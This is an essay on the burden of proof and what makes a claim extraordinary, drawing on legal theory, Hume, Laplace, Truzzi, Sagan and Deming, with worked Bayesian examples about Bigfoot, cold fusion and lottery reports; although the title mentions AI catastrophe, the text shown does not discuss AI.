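# The burden of proof for extraordinary claims, from Bigfoot and cold fusion to AI catastrophe

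## What a burden of proof is and who bears it

The burden of proof is the obligation of one side in a dispute to give enough support for its position. If that side fails, the other side's position stands. Lawyers, scientists and philosophers all use the term, and it often comes up in arguments about claims that most informed people find hard to believe, such as that an unknown ape exists or that alien spacecraft have visited Earth.

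Suppose a hiker tells a friend that a large, unknown ape lives in the forests of Washington State. She asks how he knows, and he shows her a blurred photograph and a plaster cast of a footprint. She answers that a bear or a prankster could account for both. "You can't prove it isn't there," he says. She replies that she doesn't have to, because it's his job to prove that it is.

He is right that she has not searched the forest and cannot prove that the ape is absent. But they now also disagree about who loses the argument if neither produces anything further. Each counts the other's lack of proof in their own favour. Looking harder at the photograph will not settle this disagreement, so they need a rule for placing the burden of proof and a reason to accept it.

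### The burden and the standard

Courts often have to reach a verdict on thin evidence. *Burden of Proof* (Walton, 1988) describes a civil case in which a customer says she left a dress at a dry cleaner's. She has lost the receipt, and the cleaner shows that his books contain no record of the dress. The judge rules for the cleaner, because the customer had to prove that she delivered the dress and could not. If the law had instead required the cleaner to prove that the dress never arrived, she might well have won on the same facts.

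The standard of proof is how strong the support for a claim must be, which is a separate question from who bears the burden. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens of Persuasion and Proof in Everyday Argumentation*, list the usual standards in common-law courts, from lowest to highest. In most civil cases, the party making the claim needs a preponderance of the evidence, which roughly means that the claim is more likely true than not. Some civil cases require "clear and convincing" evidence. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

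The accuser bears the burden in both criminal and civil trials, and only the standard of proof differs. A jury can therefore acquit a man of assault and a civil court can order him to pay damages for the same blow, without either making a mistake. Outside court, people often confuse the burden with the standard. The hiker might accept that the burden is his and still complain that his friend has set the standard so high that no photograph, cast or tuft of hair could meet it. That complaint may be fair, and his friend doesn't answer it by repeating that the burden is the hiker's.

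### Evidential and prudential burdens

The philosophers Pigliucci and Boudry (2013), in *Prove it! The Burden of Proof Game in Science vs. Pseudoscience Disputes*, distinguish two grounds for assigning a burden of proof. An evidential burden depends only on how plausible each position is, given shared background knowledge, while a prudential burden also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake would be.

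Their example is the safety of food additives. A toxicologist who only wants to know whether an additive is harmful has no reason to fear one error more than the other, since either would leave her with a false belief. For a health agency, the errors have different consequences. Wrongly accepting that the additive is harmful (a false positive) deprives shoppers of a useful preservative, while wrongly rejecting that claim (a false negative) lets people fall ill. An agency that considers illness much worse may require the manufacturer to show that the additive is safe. The precautionary principle rests on this reasoning. Criminal law guards more against false positives, because convicting an innocent person seems worse than acquitting a guilty one.

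Some simple arithmetic makes the connection exact. Let *p* be the probability of the claim once all the evidence is in, *F* the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative. Accepting the claim carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and rejecting it carries an expected cost of *p* × *N*. Accepting is therefore the cheaper course only when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *N*).

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is one half, which resembles the civil standard. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold for convicting rises to 10/11, or about 91 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because courts attach no official number to reasonable doubt. If missing a harmful additive is a hundred times as bad as banning a harmless one, the threshold for treating the additive as harmful falls to 1/101, or about one per cent. The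 manufacturer then has to bring the probability of harm below that figure, so in practice the burden has passed to the side that denies the harm.

However high the costs, the probability *p* stays in the formula. Pigliucci and Boudry likewise argue that however much people fear cancer from mobile phones, they must also ask how plausible it is that low-energy radiation causes it, or precaution will paralyse policy. The costs need scrutiny too. In Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is the safer bet, the supposed cost of wrongly disbelieving is eternal damnation. That cost comes from a particular Christian theology, whose truth is itself in dispute.

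### Global and local burdens

Burdens also differ in how long they last. A global burden applies to the claim a party ultimately wants to establish and stays fixed for the whole dispute. Local burdens apply to single steps in the argument and pass back and forth as each side challenges the other. Pigliucci and Boudry take this distinction from work on legal argument by Henry Prakken and his colleagues, and Walton drew a similar one in the 1980s.

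They give the example of a trial in which one side questions a witness's honesty because he has financial ties to the defendant. That side has to give some reason for its suspicion, and a real conflict of interest is usually a good reason to distrust a witness. If the tie exists, the side that called him has to explain why the court should believe him anyway. Each side has then carried a burden in the smaller dispute about the witness, while the burden of proving guilt has stayed with the prosecution throughout.

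People who confuse the two levels often answer one objection and then say "the burden has shifted", as if their opponent now had to prove the whole case. Pigliucci and Boudry come close to this mistake when they write that the global burden on human-caused climate change has moved from the scientists to the sceptics, since on their own definition a global burden does not move. It is more consistent to say that the climate scientists met their burden and so closed that dispute. Anyone who wants to reopen it starts a new dispute, against a changed background, and bears the global burden in it.

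### Three rules for placing the burden

The simplest rule puts the burden of proof on whoever makes a claim. A Latin legal maxim likewise places the burden on the one who speaks, not the one who denies. The rule suits the conversation about the ape, in which the hiker made a claim and his friend asked about it. It is harder to apply when both sides make claims. If she had told him that no such ape exists, each would have had to give the other an argument. For a "mixed" dispute like this, *A Pragmatic View of the Burden of Proof* (2002) treats the open question as which side should defend its view first, and the simple rule doesn't answer that. The rule also ignores what the listeners already accept. Walton notes that a proposition every participant accepts may need no evidence, even though somebody has asserted it.

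Many sceptics prefer a different rule, which puts the burden on whoever makes the "positive" claim that something exists or happened. Pigliucci and Boudry reject it for two reasons, one of them purely logical. Any statement that something exists can be reworded as a denial, because "something is A" means the same as "it is false that everything is not A" (in symbols, ∃x A(x) is equivalent to ¬∀x ¬A(x)). The hiker could therefore say that he affirms nothing and only denies that every animal in the forest is something other than an unknown ape. Under the positive-claim rule, this change of wording alone would shift the burden to his friend, since she affirms a statement about every animal in the forest.

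A defender of the rule could answer that the asymmetry is more than grammatical. One carcass would prove that Bigfoot exists, while no single walk through the woods would prove that it does not. The psychologist Terence Hines, whom Pigliucci and Boudry quote, bases the burden on this kind of difference, observing that people often cannot disprove even a clearly ridiculous claim, such as the existence of Santa Claus. The asymmetry is real, but it concerns how hard a thing is to prove, and a person can have a duty to prove something difficult.

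The other reason to doubt the positive-claim rule is that it gives the wrong answer about the Holocaust. Historians affirm that the Nazis used the poison gas Zyklon B in their concentration camps, and Holocaust deniers reject this. The historians make the positive claim, but the burden lies with the deniers, because historians produced the evidence long ago and anyone who now rejects their conclusion has to overcome it. The rule seems reliable in arguments about the paranormal only because believers in spaceships, psychic forces and auras are usually the ones affirming that something exists.

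The remaining rule, which Pigliucci and Boudry defend, puts the burden on whoever departs from what informed people already have reason to believe. Under this rule, the hiker bears the burden because his claim is improbable given what zoologists know. The more improbable a claim is given well-supported background knowledge, the more extraordinary it is. Judging this starts with the claim's prior probability, which is how probable it is before anyone counts the new evidence.

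If the burden of proof depends on prior probabilities, we need to know whose to use. Pigliucci and Boudry imagine a ufologist who, after so many sightings, now considers any unexplained light in the sky more likely than not to be an alien craft. His beliefs may be consistent with one another, but if consistency were enough, people could place the burden wherever they liked. Pigliucci and Boudry therefore require both sides to start from common background knowledge, and they rely on agreement among the relevant experts when no objective figure is available. Most astronomers think life elsewhere is quite plausible but that it is extremely unlikely any of it has crossed interstellar space to reach Earth, so the burden falls on the ufologist.

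Someone who believes in UFOs can reply that ufologists are experts too, and that they agree with him. Pigliucci and Boudry answer that the experts who count are those inside established science, since ufologists have not yet persuaded other scientists that they have any expertise. Taken alone, this sounds like a way for established scientists to exclude outsiders. It is more convincing in the case of UFOs because the claim depends on things like the distances between stars and the engineering of spacecraft, which people outside ufology have studied for other reasons. It helps much less when the experts are divided or when nobody has relevant expertise. Pigliucci and Boudry accept that where experts have no view, the burden arguably rests on the person with the new or interesting claim, so something close to the assertion rule still applies in those cases.

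The rule also settles questions only provisionally. If engineers discovered a practical way to travel between stars, the prior probability of alien visits would rise, and the argument over who bears the burden would reopen.

### Doubting, denying and declining to look

The hiker's friend can take at least three positions. She can decline to believe in the ape, assert that there is no ape, or decline to spend her weekend looking for it. People regularly confuse these positions.

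The sociologist Marcello Truzzi, who co-founded the best-known American sceptics' committee and later fell out with it, distinguished doubt from denial in *On Pseudo-Skepticism*, an editorial in his journal Zetetic Scholar (1987). He accepted that the claimant bears the burden of proof, and that the burden grows heavier as the claim grows more extraordinary. In his view, a true sceptic holds only that the claimant has not proved the claim, and so has nothing to prove. But he argued that a critic who says the claim is false has also made a claim and must prove it. Truzzi used the term "pseudo-skeptics" for critics who deny a claim but, like doubters, say they have nothing to prove.

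Truzzi's examples come mostly from experiments on psychic powers. Suppose a critic discovers that a subject had an opportunity to cheat. This weakens the experiment, perhaps fatally, because it is no longer airtight. But it does not show that the subject cheated, and a critic who claims that he did needs evidence. Truzzi allowed that a known cheat who gets another opportunity has probably taken it. He also pointed out that a critic's explanation can itself be extraordinary, such as that a UFO was a giant plasma or that a subject picked up cues through abnormally sharp hearing.

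Truzzi also had a warning for believers. The Italian criminologist Cesare Lombroso defended the medium Eusapia Palladino by arguing that the existence of wigs does not disprove the existence of real hair. That is true, but it does not show that any particular head of hair is real.

Truzzi's point fits a comparison that Walton credits to the nineteenth-century writer Richard Whately. A person without the burden of proof is like troops in a fort, who can easily hold it but lose if they march out to fight in the open. The friend who says "you haven't shown me enough" is still inside the fort. Once she says "your neighbour faked that footprint", she has left it, and the hiker may ask how she knows.

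Still, Truzzi separates doubt from denial too sharply. If the background knowledge against a claim is strong, suspending judgement understates the case against it. Someone who says "there is almost certainly no such ape" does take on a burden, but zoologists' existing knowledge may already meet most of it. By Truzzi's own principle, an ordinary claim like hers needs only ordinary support. Someone who offers a specific counter-explanation, naming who or what made a footprint, takes on a heavier burden because she needs evidence about that particular footprint.

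People can decline to investigate a claim because of the time and money it would take, without taking a view on whether it is true, but they should not then report that the claim failed a test they did not run. A laboratory may turn down a proposal that its staff think could be right, or run a cheap test of an idea they think is wrong. Pigliucci and Boudry remark that they could easily prove that neither of them has a million dollars in his pocket, but that they have no obligation to empty their pockets whenever someone suggests otherwise.

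### Whether probabilities should replace burdens

Some critics think we should talk about burdens of proof only in court, where a decision has to be made for one party or the other. In most discussions, they say, nobody has to deliver a verdict, and people may just become more or less confident. Walton and Macagno report that the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford consider the move from law to everyday argument a "hasty transference". They also cite Richard Gaskins, who thinks that talk of burdens encourages a debased style of public argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong".

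Hahn and Oaksford's alternative, in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength* (2006), is to use the rules of probability to measure an argument by how far it should change a person's degree of belief. They discuss the argument that ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't. A burden theorist would object that the speaker has put the burden on the wrong side. For Hahn and Oaksford, the argument is weak because ghosts were improbable to begin with and because we have little confidence in our means of detecting them. Their account also explains why other arguments of the same form can be good, which a rule about burdens has trouble explaining.

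The informal version of the objection is that people should say "my prior is about one in a thousand, and here is why" instead of "the burden is on you". Someone who says that advocates of vaccination bear the burden, because putting foreign substances in the body is unusual, has chosen a comparison class without saying so. Vaccines could equally be classed with medical treatments that have passed trials. Stating a prior and the reasons for it makes that choice explicit, so the other side can dispute it. It also keeps both people talking, whereas saying "the burden is on you" gives one of them an excuse to stop.

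This is good advice, and anyone who talks about burdens should be able to follow it, but it does not make burdens redundant. The hiker can state a prior as easily as his friend can. If he puts the probability of the ape at 90 per cent and she puts it at one in a thousand, they now disagree about starting points instead of burdens. They still need to work out which figure fits the knowledge they share, and whoever strays far from that knowledge has an evidential burden to explain why.

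People outside the courts also have to make decisions under a burden of proof. Walton and Macagno borrow an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which a promoter wants an investor to put money into his property and another man opposes it. The investor will pay only if he becomes convinced that the property is profitable. If he stays in doubt, he keeps his money and the opponent wins, even without having said anything. Wigmore called the promoter's position the "risk of nonpersuasion". Applicants to a journal editor or a drug regulator are in the same position. To decide, the investor needs both an estimate of how likely the property is to be profitable and a threshold for how likely is enough, which is a standard of proof. Walton and Macagno answer the charge that such standards are a lawyer's trick by citing the evidence scholar R. J. Allen, who replied to Gaskins that courts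 announce their standards to everyone in advance.

Walton and Macagno accept that some conversations have no burden of proof. Negotiations seem to have no global burden, and two people wondering where to eat have none until one of them proposes a restaurant and has to defend it. The critics are right that the word "burden" adds little when nobody needs to decide anything and both sides are willing to state their probabilities and reasons.

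The hiker and his friend might agree that the ape has one chance in ten thousand of existing and still disagree about which of them should spend the summer searching for it. Hahn and Oaksford themselves hold that arguments need rules of procedure even when everyone has an objective measure of an argument's strength, because if one side can silence the other, the strongest case may never be heard. A rule about who must answer whom, and when, is one of these rules of procedure.

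## What makes a claim extraordinary

People who tell a hiker that he must prove Bigfoot exists often add that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. The astronomer Carl Sagan made that sentence famous in *Broca's Brain* (1979), but he did not define "extraordinary". This matters because anyone who persuades others that an opponent's claim is extraordinary can then ask for more evidence than usual. Much older versions of the principle differ on what makes a claim extraordinary.

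### Hume on miracles

In *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* (2016), the geologist David Deming traces the principle to early modern disputes about miracles. In 1740 the Anglican writer Arthur Ashley Sykes conceded that reports of extraordinary facts lose credibility without "extraordinary proof". Sykes was defending the Bible and thought fulfilled prophecies supplied that proof.

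Eight years later the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Miracles*, used the same principle to argue against miracles. We trust witnesses, he argued, only because experience has taught us that they usually tell the truth. When a witness reports something we have seldom or never observed, our experience of witnesses supports the report, but our experience of the world counts against it. Hume defines a miracle as a violation of a law of nature, so all the experience that established the law counts against it. If someone said that a dead man came back to life, Hume would believe it only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to have lied or made a mistake.

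The philosopher Keith Parsons points out in *Hume on Miracles* that this argument covers only claims that rest on human testimony. It would apply to the hiker's story about what he saw, but not directly to his plaster cast.

Hume also recognised a kind of event short of a miracle, which he called "extraordinary" or "marvellous". His example is an Indian prince who refuses to believe in frost. Hume thinks the prince "reasoned justly" and needed very strong testimony to change his mind. Yet he adds in a note that frost was only unlike anything the prince knew and did not contradict his experience, because he had never seen water in a cold climate. Water hardens all at once at the freezing point instead of thickening gradually as it cools, and nothing else in the prince's experience would have led him to expect that.

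### Laplace's urn

In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1902 in English) that we sort possible events into classes and regard a class as extraordinary if it contains very few of them. Suppose an urn holds a million balls, one white and the rest black. Drawing the white ball would seem extraordinary because we sort the balls only by colour. If the balls were numbered instead, drawing number 475,813 would be just as improbable, but it would seem ordinary because nobody had put that number in a class of its own.

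Laplace concludes that the more extraordinary an event is, the stronger the proof it needs. Much like Hume, he reasons that witnesses can deceive or be deceived, and that these explanations of a report become more probable as the event becomes less probable.

The numbered balls make it hard to equate "extraordinary" with "improbable". When a newspaper prints the winning number in a lottery, readers believe it, although that number had only one chance in a million. They are right to, because a careless printer could have set any of 999,999 wrong numbers and would very rarely have set this one by mistake. By contrast, a man who wants to astonish his friends with a story about the urn will always say that he drew the white ball, so his report is weaker evidence. An improbable claim needs strong evidence, but an everyday source can sometimes supply it.

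### Truzzi and Sagan

Marcello Truzzi said he had condensed Hume and Laplace into the modern slogan. In his version, published in a 1975 letter to Parapsychology Review, he asked for extraordinary "proof". *extraordinary claims extraordinary evidence*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list (ADS-L), gives the Washington Post of 16 December 1977 as the earliest use found of Sagan's wording.

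Deming thinks Truzzi's version is impossible to meet, because nobody can prove anything with certainty in an empirical science. This reading seems too literal. In *On the Extraordinary* (1978), Truzzi asks for evidence in proportion to how extraordinary the claim is, which does not require certainty.

Truzzi begins by equating "extraordinary" with "unexpected", and Deming objects that this only describes how an observer feels. But Truzzi goes on to separate personal surprise from what scientific theory gives us reason to expect, and says only the second should count in science. An adult thirty inches tall would amaze most people, though a scientist may know such people are possible. An animal that scientists believe extinct may be familiar to the people who live near it.

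By this measure, Truzzi argued, many scientists rank paranormal claims in the wrong order. They find telepathy easier to believe in than Bigfoot because monsters sound sillier. Yet a new species of ape would require only a modest change to zoology, whereas telepathy would force psychologists to rethink a great deal. Knowledge of future events would be even more extraordinary, since physicists might have to revise their ideas of space and time.

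Sagan used his maxim while discussing levitation, alien visitors and the belief that razor blades stay sharp inside pyramids. He placed the burden of proof on those who make such proposals, but he also wrote that "the extraordinary should certainly be pursued". He thought scientists' aloofness and hostility to new ideas were as much a problem as the public's gullibility. Deming notes that Sagan organised scientific meetings on UFOs and on Immanuel Velikovsky's theories, and thought research into reincarnation worth continuing. Anyone who quotes Sagan to stop an investigation is therefore using his words for a purpose he opposed. His maxim is about how much evidence people need before they believe a claim, and they can demand a lot while still funding a search for it.

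### Surprise and majority opinion

Surprise is a poor test of whether a claim is extraordinary, though it is the easiest to apply. The astrobiologist Sean McMahon, in *Carl Sagan was wrong*, repeats the old claim that every minute you inhale a few molecules from Julius Caesar's last breath. Simple arithmetic supports this claim, even though it sounds absurd. A breath contains about 10²² molecules and the atmosphere about 10⁴⁴. If Caesar's breath has since mixed evenly through the atmosphere, each breath you take contains about one of its molecules on average. The claim needs no special evidence because it follows from what chemists already know.

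Surprise also varies from one listener to the next, so the same claim would be extraordinary in Sumatra and ordinary in Moscow. The prince was right to be cautious, given what he knew. But once he could ask people who had spent a winter in Russia, his surprise would no longer be a good reason for doubt.

Another definition treats a claim as extraordinary if it contradicts what most people believe. The sceptic Michael Shermer, whom Pigliucci and Boudry quote, says the claimant must show that his belief has more validity than "the one almost everyone else accepts". But most people may know very little about a technical question, and even a majority of specialists can dislike an idea for poor reasons.

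Deming cites a dispute in geology as a misuse of the maxim. In 2007 a group of geologists proposed that a comet or asteroid struck North America about 12,900 years ago and caused a sudden cold period, the Younger Dryas. They pointed to tiny glass and carbon spheres, extra iridium and signs of widespread fires in sediments of that age. Two critics, Nicholas Pinter and Scott Ishman, called the impact an extraordinary claim and warned that "spectacular stories" use up science's credibility. The hypothesis remains controversial, and the critics may have been right to doubt it. But geologists already knew that large objects sometimes hit the Earth. The probability of this impact depended on how often such objects strike and what else could have left the same traces, not on how spectacular the story was.

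### Deming's definition

Deming believes that a careful reading of Hume would end this sort of misuse. He reads Hume as weighing observations against observations. If people have seen released lead fall a million times, somebody who claims that lead can hang in the air needs a million and one observations of it doing so. Extraordinary evidence is then an extraordinarily large amount of the usual kind of evidence, so scientists do not need a separate standard for extraordinary claims.

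A claim is therefore extraordinary only if a huge number of observations directly contradict it. Being new or rejected by most scientists does not make it extraordinary. Deming adds that the observations must come from circumstances that match those of the claim. Before anyone built an aeroplane, people had seen countless heavy objects fall, such as stones. But stones have no wings or engines, so those observations did not make a flying machine an extraordinary idea.

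Deming treats cold fusion the same way. In his view, critics who call it extraordinary to claim that atomic nuclei can fuse and give off useful heat in a small apparatus near room temperature would have to produce a very large number of failed trials with apparatus and circumstances "identical in all respects". If experimenters have changed even one parameter, he argues, the earlier failures no longer count, and a single success makes the balance one to zero in favour of cold fusion.

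Deming worries that scientists use the maxim to protect accepted ideas from competition and don't scrutinize ordinary claims enough. He cites the Open Science Collaboration, a group of psychologists who repeated published experiments in their field. Only 47 per cent of the original effect sizes fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval of the repeat. He has a point, since an unsurprising claim can also be false.

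His definition is harder to defend. No two trials are identical in all respects. Nobody has ever dropped this particular piece of lead in this room on this day, so on a literal reading even floating lead would not be extraordinary. Deming must mean that the trials should match in the respects that matter, but he cannot learn which those are by counting trials. He sets the stones aside because he knows, from understanding how things work, that wings and engines affect whether a thing falls. He uses such knowledge to defend the aeroplane, so he cannot object when physicists use it to doubt cold fusion.

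Scientists often use theories that have succeeded in one setting to predict what will happen in another. Suppose an inventor announces an engine that runs for ever without fuel, thanks to an arrangement of magnets that nobody has tried. The claim is extremely improbable, because energy conservation has held in engines, chemical reactions and the motion of planets, and nothing about the magnets gives a reason to expect an exception. Yet by Deming's rule one demonstration would put the inventor ahead, since there are no matching failures. Physicists similarly doubted cold fusion because they had learned from other experiments how strongly nuclei repel one another.

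The score of one to zero also ignores the chance that the experimenter made a mistake. Even if nobody has run this experiment before, plenty of people have misread thermometers or overlooked a source of heat, and that record bears on how far to trust the new result. The side with more observations is also not always right. If a hundred thousand careful people independently watched a piece of lead hang in the air, a million observations of lead falling elsewhere would show only that lead does not usually hang in the air, not that all of those people were wrong.

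Laplace saw how little a tally can show when he calculated the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If an event has occurred *n* times without fail and we know nothing else about it, his rule gives the probability that it will occur next time as

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Laplace took recorded history to be five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, which makes the odds on tomorrow's sunrise 1,826,214 to one. But the same method gives only about an even chance that the sun will rise every day for the next five thousand years. He remarked that the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what causes day and night. Astronomers are confident about the sunrise because they know how the Earth turns, and more recorded sunrises would add little to their confidence.

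Deming is right about the aeroplane, although birds, which are heavier than air and fly, provide a better argument than the shortage of identical trials. He is also right that theories can fail outside the range in which people have tested them. Newton's mechanics worked for more than two centuries before turning out to be wrong near the speed of light. The further an experiment is from anything scientists have tried, the less sure they should be of what theory predicts.

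### Whether Hume was counting

Some passages in Hume do support Deming. Hume writes that a hundred experiments on one side and fifty on the other leave us doubtful, while a hundred against one give fairly strong assurance. He tells readers to subtract the smaller number from the greater.

In the story of the prince, however, Hume explicitly calls the claim about frost extraordinary, though it was not by Deming's definition. The prince had never observed water in freezing weather, so he had no contrary observations from matching circumstances. Deming's definition is closer to what Hume meant by a miracle.

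Two imaginary cases near the end of the essay are also hard to explain by counting. In one, writers in every language agree that the whole Earth was dark for eight days from the first of January 1600, and travellers everywhere find the same tradition. Hume says that philosophers should accept the darkness as certain and look for its causes. In the other, all the historians of England agree that Queen Elizabeth died on the first of January 1600, was buried for a month, and returned to rule for three more years. Hume would not believe this, and would sooner suppose that the court had faked her death, even though the trick would have been difficult and pointless.

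Hume imagines reports of a long darkness and of Queen Elizabeth returning from the dead. Neither event has a precedent, so counting past cases cannot explain why he would accept testimony only for the darkness. His reason is that we know of many other ways in which nature decays and breaks down, and these analogies make a long darkness something that testimony could establish. The comparison is imperfect, because he gives the darkness witnesses all over the world and the queen only English ones. Still, he relies on analogies rather than repetitions of the same event, so he is judging how well a claim fits everything else he knows, and counting is only one part of that.

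This supports measuring how extraordinary a claim is by how improbable it is given well-supported background knowledge, as Pigliucci and Boudry's rule for placing the burden of proof requires. That knowledge includes repeated observations, theories, analogies and the record of how often witnesses and instruments are wrong. Surprise and majority opinion can be signs that a claim conflicts with it, but neither is reliable.

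### Whose background knowledge

Objective figures for how improbable a claim is exist for only a few problems, such as estimating how common a genotype is in a population. For the rest, Pigliucci and Boudry rely on the judgment of established scientists and exclude ufologists and astrologers, who have not convinced other scientists of their expertise.

But a group might be right and still fail to convince anyone, so we should also consider what each group is expert in. A ufologist may know better than any astronomer which lights people reported over Arizona in a given year, and the astronomer should defer to the ufologist about that. An astrologer may calculate a birth chart without a mistake. Neither skill helps determine whether spacecraft can cross interstellar space or whether birth charts predict anything. Agreement within these groups is also weak evidence, because few people spend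 years studying UFOs unless they already suspect there is something to find, and those who lose that suspicion tend to leave.

Established scientists can make a similar mistake. If Truzzi was right that many of them find telepathy more believable than an unknown ape, they were judging each idea by its reputation rather than using their training. A physicist who laughs at Bigfoot is not drawing on a zoologist's knowledge. Expert agreement deserves weight when the experts are drawing on what they know, and they should be able to explain what that is.

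An expert's estimate may already take into account the evidence being weighed, which makes it unsuitable as a prior probability. Suppose a zoologist looks at the footprints, finds them worthless, and puts the chance of Bigfoot at one in ten thousand. If the hiker's friend starts from this figure and lowers it because the footprints are worthless, she has counted them twice. She should ask the zoologist how probable such an animal would be if nobody had ever reported a footprint.

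### Choosing a comparison class

Two people with the same background knowledge can still start from different probabilities for a claim, because they group it with different things. In Laplace's urn, for example, whether a ball seems extraordinary depends on whether we sort the balls by colour or by number.

The hiker's claim is only a little unusual if he describes his animal as a large mammal that zoologists have not yet described. Zoologists do discover new mammals, and he can add that local people often know an animal before any scientist does. The claim becomes extraordinary when his friend describes the same animal as an unknown ape in North America. Apart from humans, zoologists know of no ape, living or fossil, that is native to the continent, and this one is supposed to be larger than a man and to live in forests where people log, hunt and hike.

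Both descriptions fit the same animal, but the hiker's is less useful for judging its probability because it leaves out things that he and his friend both know. Most newly described mammals are small, many of them bats and rodents, so the rate at which zoologists find them is a poor guide to the chance of finding a giant ape. A reference class should account for whatever people have reason to think affects the probability, which here includes the animal's size, relatives and supposed habitat.

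A reference class can be too narrow. "Unknown apes that this hiker saw on a Tuesday" has no track record, so nobody can learn anything from it. Deming's demand for identical trials has the same fault.

A label can also carry irrelevant associations. Michel Gauquelin reported correlations between the positions of planets and facts about people's lives, and Truzzi complained that critics dismissed him because his work reminded them of astrology. Gauquelin proposed no cause, so Truzzi thought the correlations threatened no important theory in astronomy or biology. Truzzi was right that resemblance to astrology is not an argument. But if scientists know of no way for the planets to affect people's lives, they have some reason to expect no correlation, whether or not anyone proposes a cause.

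The maxim can be applied even to claims about new species. The mammalogists Robert Voss, Kristofer Helgen and Sharon Jansa, whom Deming quotes, used it in 2014 against a proposed new species of tapir from the Amazon. The dispute was over whether some of the tapirs there belonged to a separate species, not whether tapirs lived there at all. The hiker's claim would be similar if he said only that some of the black bears in Washington State belong to an unnamed species. His friend might still doubt him, but a few skulls and some DNA could be enough to change her mind.

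## How much evidence an extraordinary claim needs

The hiker's friend would want more evidence for an unknown ape than for an unnamed species of bear. She can use Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to work out how much more.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest when she states probabilities as odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 20 per cent has odds of 1 to 4. By Bayes' rule,

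odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If a blurred photograph would look the same equally often whether the animal in it was a bear or an ape, its likelihood ratio is 1 and it does not change the odds.

Suppose the hiker finds a tuft of hair and claims that an unknown ape left it. His friend gives this one chance in a million, so her odds are 1 to 999,999. A laboratory has a test that is positive 99 per cent of the time if the hair is from such an ape and 1 per cent of the time if it is not. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.01, or 99. It raises her odds to 99 to 999,999, a probability of about 1 in 10,000.

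Among a hundred million claims as improbable as this one, about a hundred are true, and 99 of those test positive. But 1 per cent of the false claims also test positive, which makes about a million false alarms. Only about one positive result in 10,000 therefore comes from a true claim. Many people expect a much higher figure because the test is right 99 per cent of the time.

A second positive result, however, raises the probability to about 1 in 100, a third to about 49 per cent and a fourth to about 99 per cent. Four unremarkable tests are therefore enough to establish a one-in-a-million claim, provided that their errors are independent, so that a false alarm in one laboratory does not make a false alarm in the next any more likely.

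She can also work backwards from a standard of proof. To bring a one-in-a-million claim to even odds, the evidence as a whole needs a likelihood ratio of about a million. To bring it to 99 per cent, it needs about 99 million. The costs of mistakes matter here as well. If *F* is the cost of a false positive and *N* the cost of a false negative, the threshold of *F* / (*F* + *N*) for accepting a claim means that accepting is the cheaper course once

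likelihood ratio > (*F* / *N*) × odds against the claim.

If wrongly rejecting the claim would be a hundred times as bad as wrongly accepting it, a likelihood ratio of ten thousand is enough.

### When every test shares a flaw

Real tests are seldom fully independent. The hiker picked up the tuft with his bare hands, and humans are apes. If his sweat contaminated the hair, every laboratory that tests it might report an ape.

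Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that contamination, fraud or some other shared error would make every test of a false claim positive. The probability that a false claim passes every test then cannot fall below one in a thousand, however many laboratories repeat the test. A true claim passes them all with a probability of at most 1, so the likelihood ratio for the whole series cannot exceed 1,000.

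| Positive results | Probability of the claim if all errors are independent | Probability with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 | about 49 per cent | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | about 99 per cent | about 1 in 1,000 |

If the results might share an error, the third adds little and the fourth adds nothing. Deming's view that extraordinary evidence is just a very large amount of ordinary evidence holds only when errors are independent.

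The friend would do better to ask for something that sweaty hands could not have produced, such as a jawbone that somebody else dug up. If the bone could also multiply the odds by at most about a thousand, for reasons unrelated to the limit on the hair, the two together could multiply them by almost a million and bring them to about even. Independent replication by a different method is therefore stronger evidence than repetition of the same one. But the two methods must not be open to the same mistake or fraud. A prankster with a contact at a zoo could supply both the hair and the jawbone, and the chance of such a prank would then limit what the two can prove together.

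She can also make a shared error less likely by collecting fresh hair herself, wearing gloves, and sending it out in unlabelled packets mixed with packets of bear hair. That might cut the chance to one in a hundred thousand, which would raise the ceiling to a hundred thousand. No number of repeat tests on the old tuft could raise it that far.

### Lottery numbers and Caesar's breath

People often accept very improbable claims on ordinary evidence, such as a newspaper's report of the winning number in a lottery with ten million numbers. This doesn't contradict the maxim about extraordinary claims, because a misprint would rarely produce that particular number, which makes the report strong evidence. The odds form of Bayes' theorem shows how strong the evidence is.

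Suppose the newspaper misprints one winning number in a thousand. If the printed number won, the chance of seeing it in the paper was 0.999. If another number won, the printer must have made a mistake and produced this number out of 9,999,999 wrong ones. The chance of that is about one in ten billion. The likelihood ratio is therefore about ten billion, which outweighs odds of ten million to one against. Readers can be 99.9 per cent confident in the number, just as they are in the paper's lottery results generally.

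A stranger in a bar who says he holds the winning lottery ticket is less credible than a printed report of the winning number, although each claim started with one chance in ten million of being true. This is because a misprint could produce any number, while a liar would always claim the jackpot. If one losing player in ten thousand would tell this lie, the stranger's word has a likelihood ratio of about ten thousand, which raises the probability that he won to only about one in a thousand.

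The same difference explains an example that seems to point the other way. In *Do extraordinary claims really require extraordinary evidence?*, the ophthalmologist Weinberg imagines an employee called Homer who is late because of traffic 98 per cent of the time and because of alien abduction the other 2 per cent. Homer gives the true reason 95 per cent of the time. Over a thousand late arrivals he blames aliens 68 times, and he is right in only 19 of them, or 28 per cent. A newspaper with the same 95 per cent accuracy would be right about 95 per cent of the lottery numbers it printed. But Homer has only two excuses, so whenever traffic delays him and he gives a false reason, he blames aliens. To judge a claim by a witness's general reliability, we also need to know how often his mistakes would produce that particular claim.

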